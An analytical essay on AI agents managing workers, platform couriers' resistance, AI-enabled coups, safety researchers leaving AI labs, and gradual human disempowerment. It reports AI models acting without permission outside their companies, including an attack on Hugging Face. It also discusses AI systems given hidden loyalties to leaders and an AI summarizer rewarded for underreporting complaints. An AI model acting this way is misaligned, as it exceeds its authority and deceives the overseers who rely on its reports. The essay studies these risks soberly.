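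Workers and managers in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) discussed "manager clones", AI agents that stand in for a particular manager. One manager was happy for a clone to approve travel requests while the boss was away. Another was comfortable with a clone clarifying what she had already decided, but uneasy when it began "creating new responses".

How an organization treats people who disagree with a system may matter more than how capable the system is. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers who used AI or other decision software in healthcare, finance and management. Doctors checked and overruled the software as a normal part of their job. A recruiting director was also allowed to disagree with a recommendation, but had to defend that choice to the team: "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

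The difficulty of overruling a system keeps warehouse supervisors from cancelling its warnings. A language model could make overruling harder, because a supervisor who disagrees may have to answer a page of fluent reasons rather than dispute a score. But written reasons can contain factual errors that the supervisor can point out.

Loan officers in the same study had to explain a system's refusals. Sometimes a customer's bankruptcy had followed a medical crisis or a natural disaster, but the officers had few ways to enter this into the system. An agent that could read the officers' account of such circumstances might fix this, if the bank let it change the decision.

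### How models hand out work

A manager who assigns tasks has to decide how much workers' preferences matter. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people and 21 language models to play a manager who gives each project to either a human worker or an AI. The manager was told how accurate the worker and the AI would probably be, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with other work. Enjoyment was scored up to 100 points, with negative scores for projects the worker would dislike.

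The researchers fitted a model in which the chance of choosing the human depends on

a × (human's accuracy − AI's accuracy) + b × enjoyment.

The ratio a / b is the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy. Among people, it was about 3 for low-stakes projects and 6 for high-stakes ones. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, people would need to expect roughly 30 points of enjoyment to give the human a low-stakes project, and about 61 for a high-stakes one.

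The models' choices depended much more on the stakes than people's did. On low-stakes projects, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did. On high-stakes projects, 19 gave it less, and 11 had an exchange rate above 20. At that rate, a 5-point difference in accuracy outweighs even the maximum enjoyment, so the worker's preference can't change the decision.

The projects were imaginary, and the participants would never have to face a disappointed worker. But the experiment suggests how much control an agent could give to whoever writes its instructions. If a company tells 500 human supervisors that a project is important, many will still let a worker keep a task she enjoys. Most of 500 copies of a model given the same message will probably stop considering her enjoyment at once.

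### Removing layers of management

The drug company Bayer announced in 2024 that it would restructure 100,000 positions and have employees manage themselves in teams that choose new projects every 90 days. Kohlbry reports in *The Last Manager* that the company planned to drop 99% of its 1,362-page handbook, remove thousands of middle managers and save about $2.15 billion. Its chief executive blamed bureaucracy for slow growth. The restructuring is weak evidence about AI, because a company can want fewer managers without having software to replace them.

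Craig Gent argues in *Cyberboss* (2024) that for most practical work, people are still cheaper and easier to replace than robots. Kohlbry, reviewing the book, adds that the same is not true of managers, so a company may gain more from automating the assignment of work than the lifting of boxes.

When each manager can oversee more people, a company needs fewer managers and may need fewer layers of them. Suppose a company has 4,096 workers and every manager oversees eight people. It needs 512 first-line managers, 64 above them, 8 above those and one chief executive, or 585 in all. If AI lets every manager oversee 16 people, the company needs one layer fewer and less than half as many managers: 256 first-line managers, 16 above them and one chief executive, or 273 in all.

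Each remaining manager has twice as many people to keep track of. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, this overload would normally give subordinates more real authority, but it may not if an agent answers the workers' questions and checks their work. The company would also need the cooperation of fewer supervisors, which could weaken a check on those at the top.

Thin supervision leaves some room for disobedience. In Lee, Lee and Mutlu's interviews, a crew member at a chain said a scheduling system was like a new manager, and that somebody now came in once a week to check that staff were following it. Another said staff followed the system for a while after such checks and then went back to doing what they preferred. An AI agent that read messages and schedules every day would notice such lapses much sooner than a weekly visitor.

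AI has not always changed how companies organize work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers with AI wrote fewer emails but spent about as much time in meetings as before. Much of management is getting people to agree, and writing fewer emails does not remove the need for that.

### What agents can do now

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures agents by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers a program can check, compared with about an hour in March 2025. An agent at that level could probably do many of a manager's self-contained tasks, such as rebuilding a month's roster after a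 site closes.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for decisions about people. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task. If it succeeds at half of 27-hour tasks, it would succeed at about 97.5% of one-hour tasks. If it handled 200 one-hour disciplinary cases in a month, it would get about five wrong. Some human managers may do worse, but a company would still need a way to find the agent's mistakes.

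Models are weaker at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model through trial and error when a program can check the answer, but this is harder when success is vague or takes years to appear, as with whether a manager promoted the right person.

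The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65% against the group's standards in October 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in a November test of six models, but no model met the employee standard on any task. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about three weeks, so a company should not build its plans around today's weaknesses.

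One of the failures Hong found was that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with this bias would judge staff poorly. It might also give too many tasks to AI, because it would rely on its own assessments of accuracy, whereas the managers in Collins and colleagues' experiment could take the accuracy figures for granted.

Agents are more useful for carrying out a manager's routine decisions, although they still make mistakes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. A company could let such an agent fill in rosters that a supervisor can correct, but would want somebody to check its changes to payroll.

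### Applying targets and setting them

People managed by an AI agent may not be able to tell whether it was given a target or set the target itself. Suppose an executive tells an agent to have the existing staff answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. The agent moves some breaks, and advisers who dislike this can argue with the executive about the target.

Now suppose the executive tells the agent to cut costs by 10% without losing customers. The agent might score advisers on call length, shorten their breaks and give the easiest customers to the fastest advisers. The executive chose none of these rules and may not know they exist. Real authority over how advisers work would have passed to the agent, although the executive could still take it back.

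Software simpler than AI agents has set numerical targets for years. In the British warehouses Gent studied, the targets depended on how many orders came in, and Kohlbry quotes Gent's finding that "no one could say how" they were set. That resembles a shift of control from humans to systems, but Gent studied the people on the warehouse floor, and someone in a distant office may have known the formula.

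An agent with a broad goal can also choose what to measure. Choosing a measure is much like designing a test, and METR's staff found the models' work on test design useless. So agents currently seem weakest at the part of management that would give them the most control. Companies may still let agents choose the measures, because a bad measure can appear to work for months. For example, average call length falls quickly if advisers hang up on difficult customers, but those customers may not leave until their contracts end.

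A company can track who sets its targets by recording which ones a person chose, which an agent proposed and a person approved, and which an agent set alone. It can then tell the agent to drop a target and check whether it disappears from the next month's rosters and scores. The record will be misleading if people approve the agent's proposals without reading them.

### Whether agents amplify the three shifts

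Agents seem most likely to amplify the shift of information from workers to the firm, because the firm no longer needs people to do the reading and listening. The calculation for 1,000 employees shows that companies can afford to use agents for this, but not how many do. The effect on workers' discretion is more uncertain, since workers can use AI too.

The best evidence that AI widens workers' discretion comes from software. In a study reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Hoffmann and co-authors followed 187,489 developers on the coding platform GitHub, which gave some of them free access to an AI coding assistant. Developers with access spent more of their effort on coding and less on managing projects, and worked with far fewer collaborators. But another study in the review found that projects spent 8% more time on coordination after adopting the same tool. The developers were mostly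 working on open projects, where nobody can order them to spend the time saved on something else, as an employer can.

The assistants employees use can also give information to the firm. An adviser who asks a company chatbot how to handle a refund can decide more by herself, without waiting for a supervisor. But if the company keeps the conversation, it learns what she did not know.

Agents can turn workers into supervisors of a kind. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 trial at the Chinese company Alibaba in which 302 customer service workers oversaw an AI agent that handled some of their chats, while 345 others handled all of theirs alone. For chats that the agent could handle, Alibaba paid workers per chat, whether the agent or the worker answered. Workers paid this way have a reason to oversee many chats quickly and little reason to spend ten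 minutes correcting one answer. The company extended the system to everyone the day after the trial ended.

AI agents could either strengthen or weaken the shift of control from supervisors to headquarters. Headquarters can use agents to decide exceptions and hear excuses, which would take away much of what supervisors still control. But supervisors can use agents to make a better case to headquarters. The Polish manager who knew that rain in Germany increased orders could have an agent compare ten years of weather and sales, and send headquarters a forecast. Headquarters might find the forecast harder to ignore, though the manager would still need permission to act on it.

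There is so far more reason to expect AI agents to amplify the shift of control from humans to systems than evidence that they do. In some ways agents are easier to control than older software. An executive who could never have rewritten a scheduling program can tell an agent in plain English to stop giving anyone a late shift followed by an early one. But it is harder to know what else influences the agent's decisions, because much of that comes from its training and nobody at the company wrote it down.

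Collins and colleagues found large differences between models that received the same instructions. When the models were told nothing about the stakes, GPT-5 usually chose the more accurate worker, while Grok 4.20 mostly gave people a project only if they were better at it and would enjoy it. A company that replaced one model with the other to save money could change who does what across the whole business without anyone deciding to. If a manager noticed and fixed it with a new instruction, people would still be in control. But a company that had already removed the supervisors who knew how the work used to be shared out might not notice.

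## Staff cooperation as a check on those in charge

Supervisors who remember how work used to be shared out can complain when that changes, quietly ignore the change or quit. Staff can also strike, leak documents or do only what the rules require. Leaders depend on their staff, so they have a reason to issue orders that staff will accept.

Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, built a theory of authority on this point in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He argued that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. People accept an order when they understand it, can carry it out, and believe it fits both the organization's purpose and their own interests. Most orders fall within what Barnard called a zone of indifference, where people obey without asking whether they should. A shop assistant will usually move a display when her manager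 asks, but she may refuse to put a new date on old meat. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, even a boss with formal authority and all the relevant information needs someone to carry out the decision.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people in a declining organization can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Exit hurts an organization only if it cannot easily replace the people it loses. Uber loses many drivers every year, but those departures put little pressure on it as long as others keep signing up. Exit can also weaken voice, because those who care most are often the first to leave. But leaders may listen more carefully to someone who could leave.

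Staff who work to rule, doing only what the rules require, can reveal how much their employer relies on effort that nobody ordered, such as the Polish managers' secret corrections to Amazon's forecasts.

### Log-offs, shared information and strikes

Platform workers rarely share a workplace, but they can still withhold their work together. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were switching off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers logged back on to get the higher fares. Members of #DeclineNow, a Facebook group for couriers on the American app DoorDash, agreed to turn down any order that paid less than $7. If one courier refuses alone, the order goes to somebody else, so the method works only if most nearby couriers join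 in.

Workers also share information that platforms do not give them. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients could rate workers and refuse to pay for their work, but workers could not rate clients. Two researchers, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, built Turkopticon, a browser add-on that let workers do so. Workers could then avoid clients who paid badly, although the ratings gave them no power over Amazon's rules.

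Strikes have sometimes won more. In August 2016, Deliveroo tried to move some London couriers from £7 an hour plus £1 per delivery to £3.75 per delivery with no hourly pay. Anyone who made fewer than about two and a half deliveries an hour would have earned less. After the couriers struck for several days, the company stopped insisting on the new terms, but it later moved most of its British couriers to payment per delivery.

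Greek couriers won a more lasting concession. In September 2021 the delivery company efood told 115 of them to become self-employed or lose their contracts. Couriers went on strike, many customers deleted the app, and within days the company offered permanent employment to about 2,000 couriers. An employment contract is harder to undo than a pay formula, which a platform can change with a software update. Both strikes are well known partly because they succeeded, so they do not show how often strikes work.

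### What platform managers do about resistance

Most research on this subject relies on what workers report. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) instead interviewed 17 managers, most of them more than once (37 interviews in total). The managers came from ten food and grocery delivery platforms, in jobs ranging from machine learning to public affairs. Five had left their platform within the previous two years.

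Managers often discovered couriers' tricks by luck, sometimes after a week or two. They looked for oddities in the data, such as a courier who finished an improbable number of orders in a short time. They noticed some tricks only after couriers across a whole market had adopted them. A widely shared trick may therefore help more couriers but stop working sooner.

| What some couriers did | How platforms responded | What changed for other couriers |
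|---|---|---|
| Refused orders together to push up the fee | Capped the fee, at £45 on one platform | They could not earn more than the cap on any order |
| Faked their location | Released new versions of the app and planned a code to scan at the restaurant | They faced closer location checks |
| Rented, swapped or duplicated accounts | Required facial recognition at regular intervals | They had to keep proving who they were |
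| Marked food as delivered when it was not | Required a two-digit code at handover | They spent extra time on deliveries |

One manager said that wider use of the handover code had cut false deliveries to a tenth of their previous level. Some platforms also punished couriers in steps, with a notice, a warning, a temporary block and finally a permanent one. Another platform blocked couriers for a couple of hours as soon as it detected a suspicious transaction, and they could also lose their bonus.

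Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers who exploit gaps in a system act as its unpaid testers. Managers close each gap, and each closure may leave couriers with less room to act, including those who never exploited the gap.

This is convincing about particular loopholes, but less so about the overall balance of control. Couriers can still hold out for a few pounds more under a £45 cap, because the cap is far above what most deliveries pay. Several of the acts in the study were also not really resistance, since a courier who keeps a customer's dinner is probably not objecting to how the platform manages couriers. And platforms might have added many of these controls anyway. One manager recalled that nobody cared about fraud in 2015 and 2016, when the business was growing, and another said that country heads still clashed with the fraud team because they wanted growth.

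Managers responded differently to strikes. One estimated that a strike before Valentine's Day had cost the platform "13k" and called that "peanuts". When too few couriers are online, that platform's software can remove busy restaurants from the app so that customers do not order food nobody will deliver. The company also stopped updating its software during strikes, because if an update had broken the app, newspapers might have reported that the strikers had brought it down.

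But managers could not settle a strike with the software. They had to find out what the couriers wanted, and they worried about the platform's reputation and its investors. Some platforms met unions or had a team to negotiate with couriers. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that open collective action is more likely to win talks and concessions, while covert tricks tend to lead to new restrictions on everyone.

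Managers have some power to decide whether they are facing industrial action or gaming. The study classes refusing orders together as industrial action and triggering a higher fee as gaming, although couriers might refuse orders together in order to trigger a higher fee. One manager said that an unannounced walkout could look as though a competitor was paying more. Couriers who want to negotiate therefore have good reason to announce what they are doing and why.

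The researchers had no internal documents and did not interview couriers about the same events. Managers may also like to say their systems can cope with anything, so the claim that strikes cost the platforms little needs checking against their accounts.

### When leaders need fewer people

A delivery platform needs people to carry the food, however good its software is. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use AI that was better than the top human experts at planning, weapons development and hacking to seize control of a country. Today even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. Leaders could need far fewer people if AI systems did this work, and those systems might never refuse.

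*AI-enabled coups*, a summary from Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works, lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI. They could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Someone could also build hidden loyalties into AI systems that other people trust, or a few people could keep the most dangerous AI capabilities to themselves.

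An order is less likely to be carried out when more people must independently agree to it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten people, and each has a 30% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If AI agents that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.7², or 49%. Now suppose the agents also have a 30% chance of refusing, but all eight are copies of one model and make the same decision. The order then depends on three independent decisions instead of ten, and its chance of success is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the eight copies are a weaker check than the eight people they replaced.

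Human staff are a weaker check than this example suggests, because people follow their colleagues and leaders choose whom to ask. At the American bank Wells Fargo, thousands of employees under pressure to meet sales targets spent several years opening millions of accounts that customers had not requested. Some employees who reported this lost their jobs. But employees also helped expose the fraud by talking to the Los Angeles Times, which described the sales pressure in 2013, three years before regulators fined the bank.

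Much of the argument about coups does not apply to an ordinary company. A retailer's chief executive has no army and cannot stop people from quitting. The retailer usually rents its AI from a developer that decides what the model will refuse to do, so the chief executive cannot easily make it loyal to one person. That would be easier with a model the company could download and retrain. Exclusive access is also less of a concern, because rivals, employees and regulators can buy much the same model.

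If AI agents replaced staff in companies, fewer people there too would see an improper order and have a chance to object. An executive who wants to hide warehouse injuries needs help from the people who record them. If AI agents keep the records, the executive may only need the agents to obey. Such abuses would do much less harm than a coup, but ordinary companies have many more opportunities for them.

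The argument also assumes that leaders can make AI do what they want, so that control moves to them rather than to the AI. If that assumption is wrong, they may find out after they have dismissed the people who could have warned them.

### Leaving Anthropic and OpenAI

The argument about coups applies much better to AI companies than to retailers, because AI companies control the models and can use new ones before anyone else. But for now, their leaders depend on researchers with rare skills, some of whom publicly opposed their employers' actions in 2026.

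Staff at leading AI companies first spoke up while still in their jobs. In July, more than 1,300 of them signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. At the end of August, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join the AI evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading AI company to invest too little in safety. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly.

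Coxon's exit seems to have strengthened the voice of those who stayed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two people who still led safety teams at Anthropic publicly confirmed parts of what Coxon had written. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that the heads of AI companies added to this attention by calling for a slowdown.

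An effect on what the companies built is harder to find. Both had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission outside the company, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic in early October. He argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI said in response it was tightening security and working more with outside testers. The same week, the company shelved the launch of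 a new model that had failed its safety tests. Because it decided this before the essay appeared, the essay could not have caused the decision, and the staff who stayed and ran the tests probably influenced it more.

On 8 October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he grants that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He also quotes Coxon, who says in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) that many former colleagues had accepted that the race would go on and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Bengio has an interest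 in the advice because he runs LawZero, a non-profit AI developer that would like to hire such people, but he can also offer some of them another job.

Hirschman described officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and discount. A safety researcher who stays at an AI company could end up in the same position, but if that researcher leaves, the company may hire someone less concerned about safety.

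The effect of leaving also depends on the job. A company may build its next model more slowly if it loses the people who train models, but if it loses safety researchers it may build the model just as fast and test it less well. Bengio wrote to researchers of all kinds, but those most likely to follow his advice probably work on safety already.

Speaking up from inside has its own risks. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. They also feared that its statements about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which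 OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the evidence, but OpenAI's remaining staff now have a reason to be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

All of this leverage could shrink if AI takes over most AI research, because a company would then be able to lose many more researchers before it had to slow down.

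### Bottlenecks, audits and pressure from outside

Automation can also give more leverage to the workers who remain. Shipping containers replaced most of the dockworkers who carried cargo by hand, but the rest can still close a port by striking. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days, and employers offered to raise wages by about 62% over six years. A company whose AI agents do nearly everything might depend just as heavily on a few people who can repair the agents or take legal responsibility for their work.

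Staff can check those in charge by withholding cooperation only while the employer has no substitute for them. In 1981, US President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who were striking illegally. They had seemed almost impossible to replace, but supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not joined the strike kept much of the traffic moving. Reagan needed those people's cooperation to break the strike, but an employer whose AI could do its specialists' work would not.

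People at a bottleneck may also use their leverage only for themselves. If specialists and clerks earn the same salary, doubling the pay of 20 specialists costs the same as giving 2,000 clerks a 1% raise, so a company could afford to keep the specialists happy while treating everyone else as it liked.

Workers can use their own software to check what a company does. In 2020, workers for the American grocery delivery company Shipt texted screenshots of their pay to an automated service built by Dana Calacci, then a researcher at MIT. The figures it extracted showed that about 40% of those who took part were earning less under Shipt's new pay formula. A language model could now extract figures from payslips in any format, and help workers who speak different languages write their demands together. But it can analyse only the records that workers have, and if they organize on the company's own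 chat system, the company may use a model to read their messages.

Customers, investors, courts and regulators can restrain leaders even when staff cannot. The Greek couriers' strike probably succeeded partly because so many customers deleted the app. Investors are a less dependable check. Delivery managers feared that strikes would deter investors, but Bengio counts shareholders among the pressures that keep AI companies racing. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public.

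Outsiders also depend on insiders for information. PressProgress could describe the targets in Amazon's Canadian warehouses because somebody leaked the documents. A company that replaces most of its supervisors with AI agents will have fewer people who could leak such documents. The agents may leave better evidence, since a log of every instruction is more reliable than a manager's memory. But the company has to keep the log, and a court or regulator has to know enough to ask for it, often because an employee tipped them off.

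## From workplace control to gradual disempowerment

A company that no longer needs its supervisors has less reason to care whether they object. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and co-authors applied similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tries to seize power.

### The argument, applied to one company

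The argument is that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that relies on income tax, for example, benefits when its citizens are healthy and employed. If AI did most of the work, institutions would lose the second reason. *Position*, a 2025 version of the argument for the machine learning conference ICML, predicts that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep their citizens represented.

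Countries that depend on oil revenue offer some support for this, since many of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast some of the incentives that helped create them.

Competition then makes it hard for firms to avoid replacing people. *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the subject by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a financial firm that adopts AI trading systems that outperform human traders. The firm gains, so its competitors copy it, and none of them feels any loss of power. Losing power in one part of society also makes it harder for people to resist losing it in another. Companies that do not need workers could use their wealth to influence governments that do not need the workers' taxes, while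 AI-made news and entertainment could change what people want from both.

Suppose a parcel company lets AI agents plan its routes, then hire its drivers, set its prices and finally propose its strategy. Each step cuts costs. Ten years later, its executives approve plans that none of them could have written. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people lose their influence over civilization's long-term course and have no realistic way to get it back. People could survive and prosper and still be disempowered in this sense. The parcel company's case does not meet that definition. The paper points out that people can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

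For the parcel company and thousands like it to end up there, four things would have to hold:

1. AI systems set objectives as well as applying them.
2. People lose the skill or information they would need to take decisions back.
3. Companies that keep people in charge lose to companies that do not.
4. Owners and governments fail to correct this.

These four are not independent, because people who have lost the skill to run a company will find it harder to correct its course. If each has a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of all four could therefore be much higher than the roughly 6% it would be if they were independent.

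### Who sets the objectives

In the best-documented cases of algorithmic management, people chose the objectives. Amazon's executives, for example, chose the limit on idle time. The pace required in the company's Canadian warehouses comes closer to a target that nobody set, because it could rise whenever workers sped up. Still, somebody had chosen the formula for calculating it and could drop that formula. An AI agent with a broad goal can pick measures that no executive has seen, but an executive can still ask for a list of them and delete some.

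The condition would hold if executives tried to change an objective and failed, or could not find out what it was. The field studies of platforms and warehouses describe no company where this happened. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the researchers interviewed drivers and warehouse workers, who could not know what the engineers were able to change.

80,000 Hours expects problems to become visible late, as AI systems pursue measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people. The parcel company might tell its agents to raise the share of parcels that drivers deliver at the first attempt, and drivers might start leaving parcels out in the rain. A manager who reads the complaints can fix that within a week, but it would take much longer if another AI system summarized the complaints and the company rewarded that system for finding few. A bad objective is therefore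 much more dangerous when people can't independently check the results.

### Whether people could take decisions back

Executives who dislike a system's decisions need people who can make better ones. In April 2020, unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's old computers, and the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The state had the authority to change its system but too few people who knew how. Many people with the skill were retired but still alive, so the shortage caused delay and expense rather than a permanent loss of control.

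Skills can also fade in people who are still doing the job. Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors reported in 2025 on doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from about 28% before the clinics introduced it to about 22% afterwards. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier, and nobody tested whether practice would restore the skill. Still, such a drop within months suggests that an organization should not assume its staff could take over again after ten years.

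Some lost skills do no harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The study counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values, or act on those values. By that standard, the parcel company could safely lose the ability to plan 10,000 routes by hand, but it would need people who can tell when a route is dangerous to drive.

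Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated institutions that keep moving their analysts from preventing problems to whichever crisis is most visible. Eventually, rebuilding the lost expertise costs more than anyone will pay. The simulated institutions reached this point within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if they had procedures for contesting AI decisions. These figures come from equations rather than observations of governments, and they depend on Sahoo's assumption that there is a point of no return. The mechanism is still plausible, because an institution could lose its expertise this way without deciding to cut it.

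Maintaining a skill can be cheap. Each week, the parcel company could have a different one of its 100 depots plan its own routes by hand. If this raised that depot's costs by 5%, the company's total costs would rise by only 0.05%. Each depot would practise about once every two years, which may be too seldom, but practising four times as often would still add just 0.2%. Keeping people able to judge the company's strategy would be harder, because executives cannot practise on a small part of it and may wait years for the result.

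### Whether competition punishes companies that keep people in charge

The argument holds only if competition is strong. Suppose companies run entirely by AI and companies that keep people in charge each start with half the market. The first group grows by 10% a year, and the table shows what happens to the second.

| Yearly growth of companies that keep people in charge | Their share of the market after 10 years | After 30 years |
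|---|---|---|
| 9% | 48% | 43% |
| 5% | 39% | 20% |
| 0% | 28% | 5% |

If keeping people in charge puts a company at only a small disadvantage, owners or governments could still act decades from now, but a large disadvantage could let rivals displace the company within a generation. This happens only if the disadvantage compounds. If keeping people in charge costs the company 1% of its revenue each year but does not slow its growth, the company earns less without shrinking relative to its rivals.

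In stock trading, competition has pushed people out of individual decisions. Trading software can react within millionths of a second, so a firm whose staff approved each trade would lose to its rivals. But people still choose what the software should trade, how much it may lose and when to switch it off. Firms that neglect these limits can also lose money. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. This cost the firm more than $400 million, and a rival took it over within a year. US regulators had already begun to halt trading automatically in shares whose prices moved too far, after a crash in 2010.

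People can therefore stop reviewing individual decisions and still control a system's aims and limits, probably at much lower cost to the company. At the department store chain Belk, letting people override the schedules even seems to have raised profits. So far, there is little sign that companies lose by keeping people in charge of aims and limits.

German company boards offer indirect evidence. In 1994 Germany stopped requiring some newly founded companies to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, but kept the rule for similar companies founded earlier. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared the two groups in 2021. Companies with worker directors invested more, and their profitability was not clearly different. Sharing control with more people did not put these companies out of business, although their competitors were also run by people. No comparable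 study exists of companies that hand their strategy to AI, because hardly any have.

### What owners control when software writes the reports

Owners can correct a company only if they know what it is doing. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in 1932 that shareholders in large American companies had lost most of their control to managers. AI could weaken shareholders' control further if the same systems ran the company and reported on it to the board.

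80,000 Hours imagines a board that changes direction against the advice of its AI systems and watches the share price collapse, because the systems had the better strategy. This board still has formal authority and can use it. It loses nothing by following the advice if it only wants profit, and it can keep a rural depot open at a loss as long as the shareholders accept less profit. The market is the main limit on this board, as it is on boards today, though the better the AI systems' strategy is, the more profit the board would give up by rejecting it.

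A board has a worse problem if it cannot tell whether the AI's advice is good. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, leaving everything to the AI is an excellent decision if its choices are worth 98% of the board's ideal, and a poor one if they are worth 60%. A board that reads only the AI's reports cannot tell which is true.

The British Post Office case shows how long an organization's owners can go without finding out about a problem. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people who ran local branches, after accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from their accounts. Some staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the software, knew it had faults. The government owned the Post Office throughout, but branch operators, journalists and courts corrected the problem instead. More than 500 operators sued, and in 2019 the High Court found that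 the software could have caused the shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions.

Horizon was ordinary software, and the people at Fujitsu who knew about its faults could have reported them. If an AI system ran the accounts alone, there might be nobody who knew about its faults and could report them. But the case shows that people can correct a serious failure after twenty years, as long as someone outside the organization suffers from it and can go to court.

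An owner can make such failures less likely by checking some facts directly. Suppose a much larger parcel company has 1,000 depots. If AI agents hid injuries at 10% of them, inspectors who visited 20 depots at random would have an 88% chance of visiting at least one of the affected depots. If the agents hid injuries at only 1% of depots, the chance would be 18%. Inspectors can look for injuries at a depot, but a visit won't help them check a claim that closing 50 depots will raise profits in five years.

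*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to Kulveit and co-authors, doubts that the people at the top would fail to notice they were losing control. If developers can make AI do what its users want, presidents and chief executives can ask a truthful assistant whether they are about to lose control. They would have strong reason to ask, and few people would need to agree on how to respond to the answer. But the essay also says this could fail, because people who benefit from handing over control may prefer assistants that play down the danger, and may dismiss anyone whose assistant warns of greater danger.

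Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument add that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. A chief executive who slows automation to keep control may have to explain lower profits to the board, which may choose someone else. Boards already replace executives this way, but the replacement is another person they can dismiss. The defenders have not yet explained why every owner and board would keep rewarding choices that reduce their own power.

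### Whether owning capital secures control

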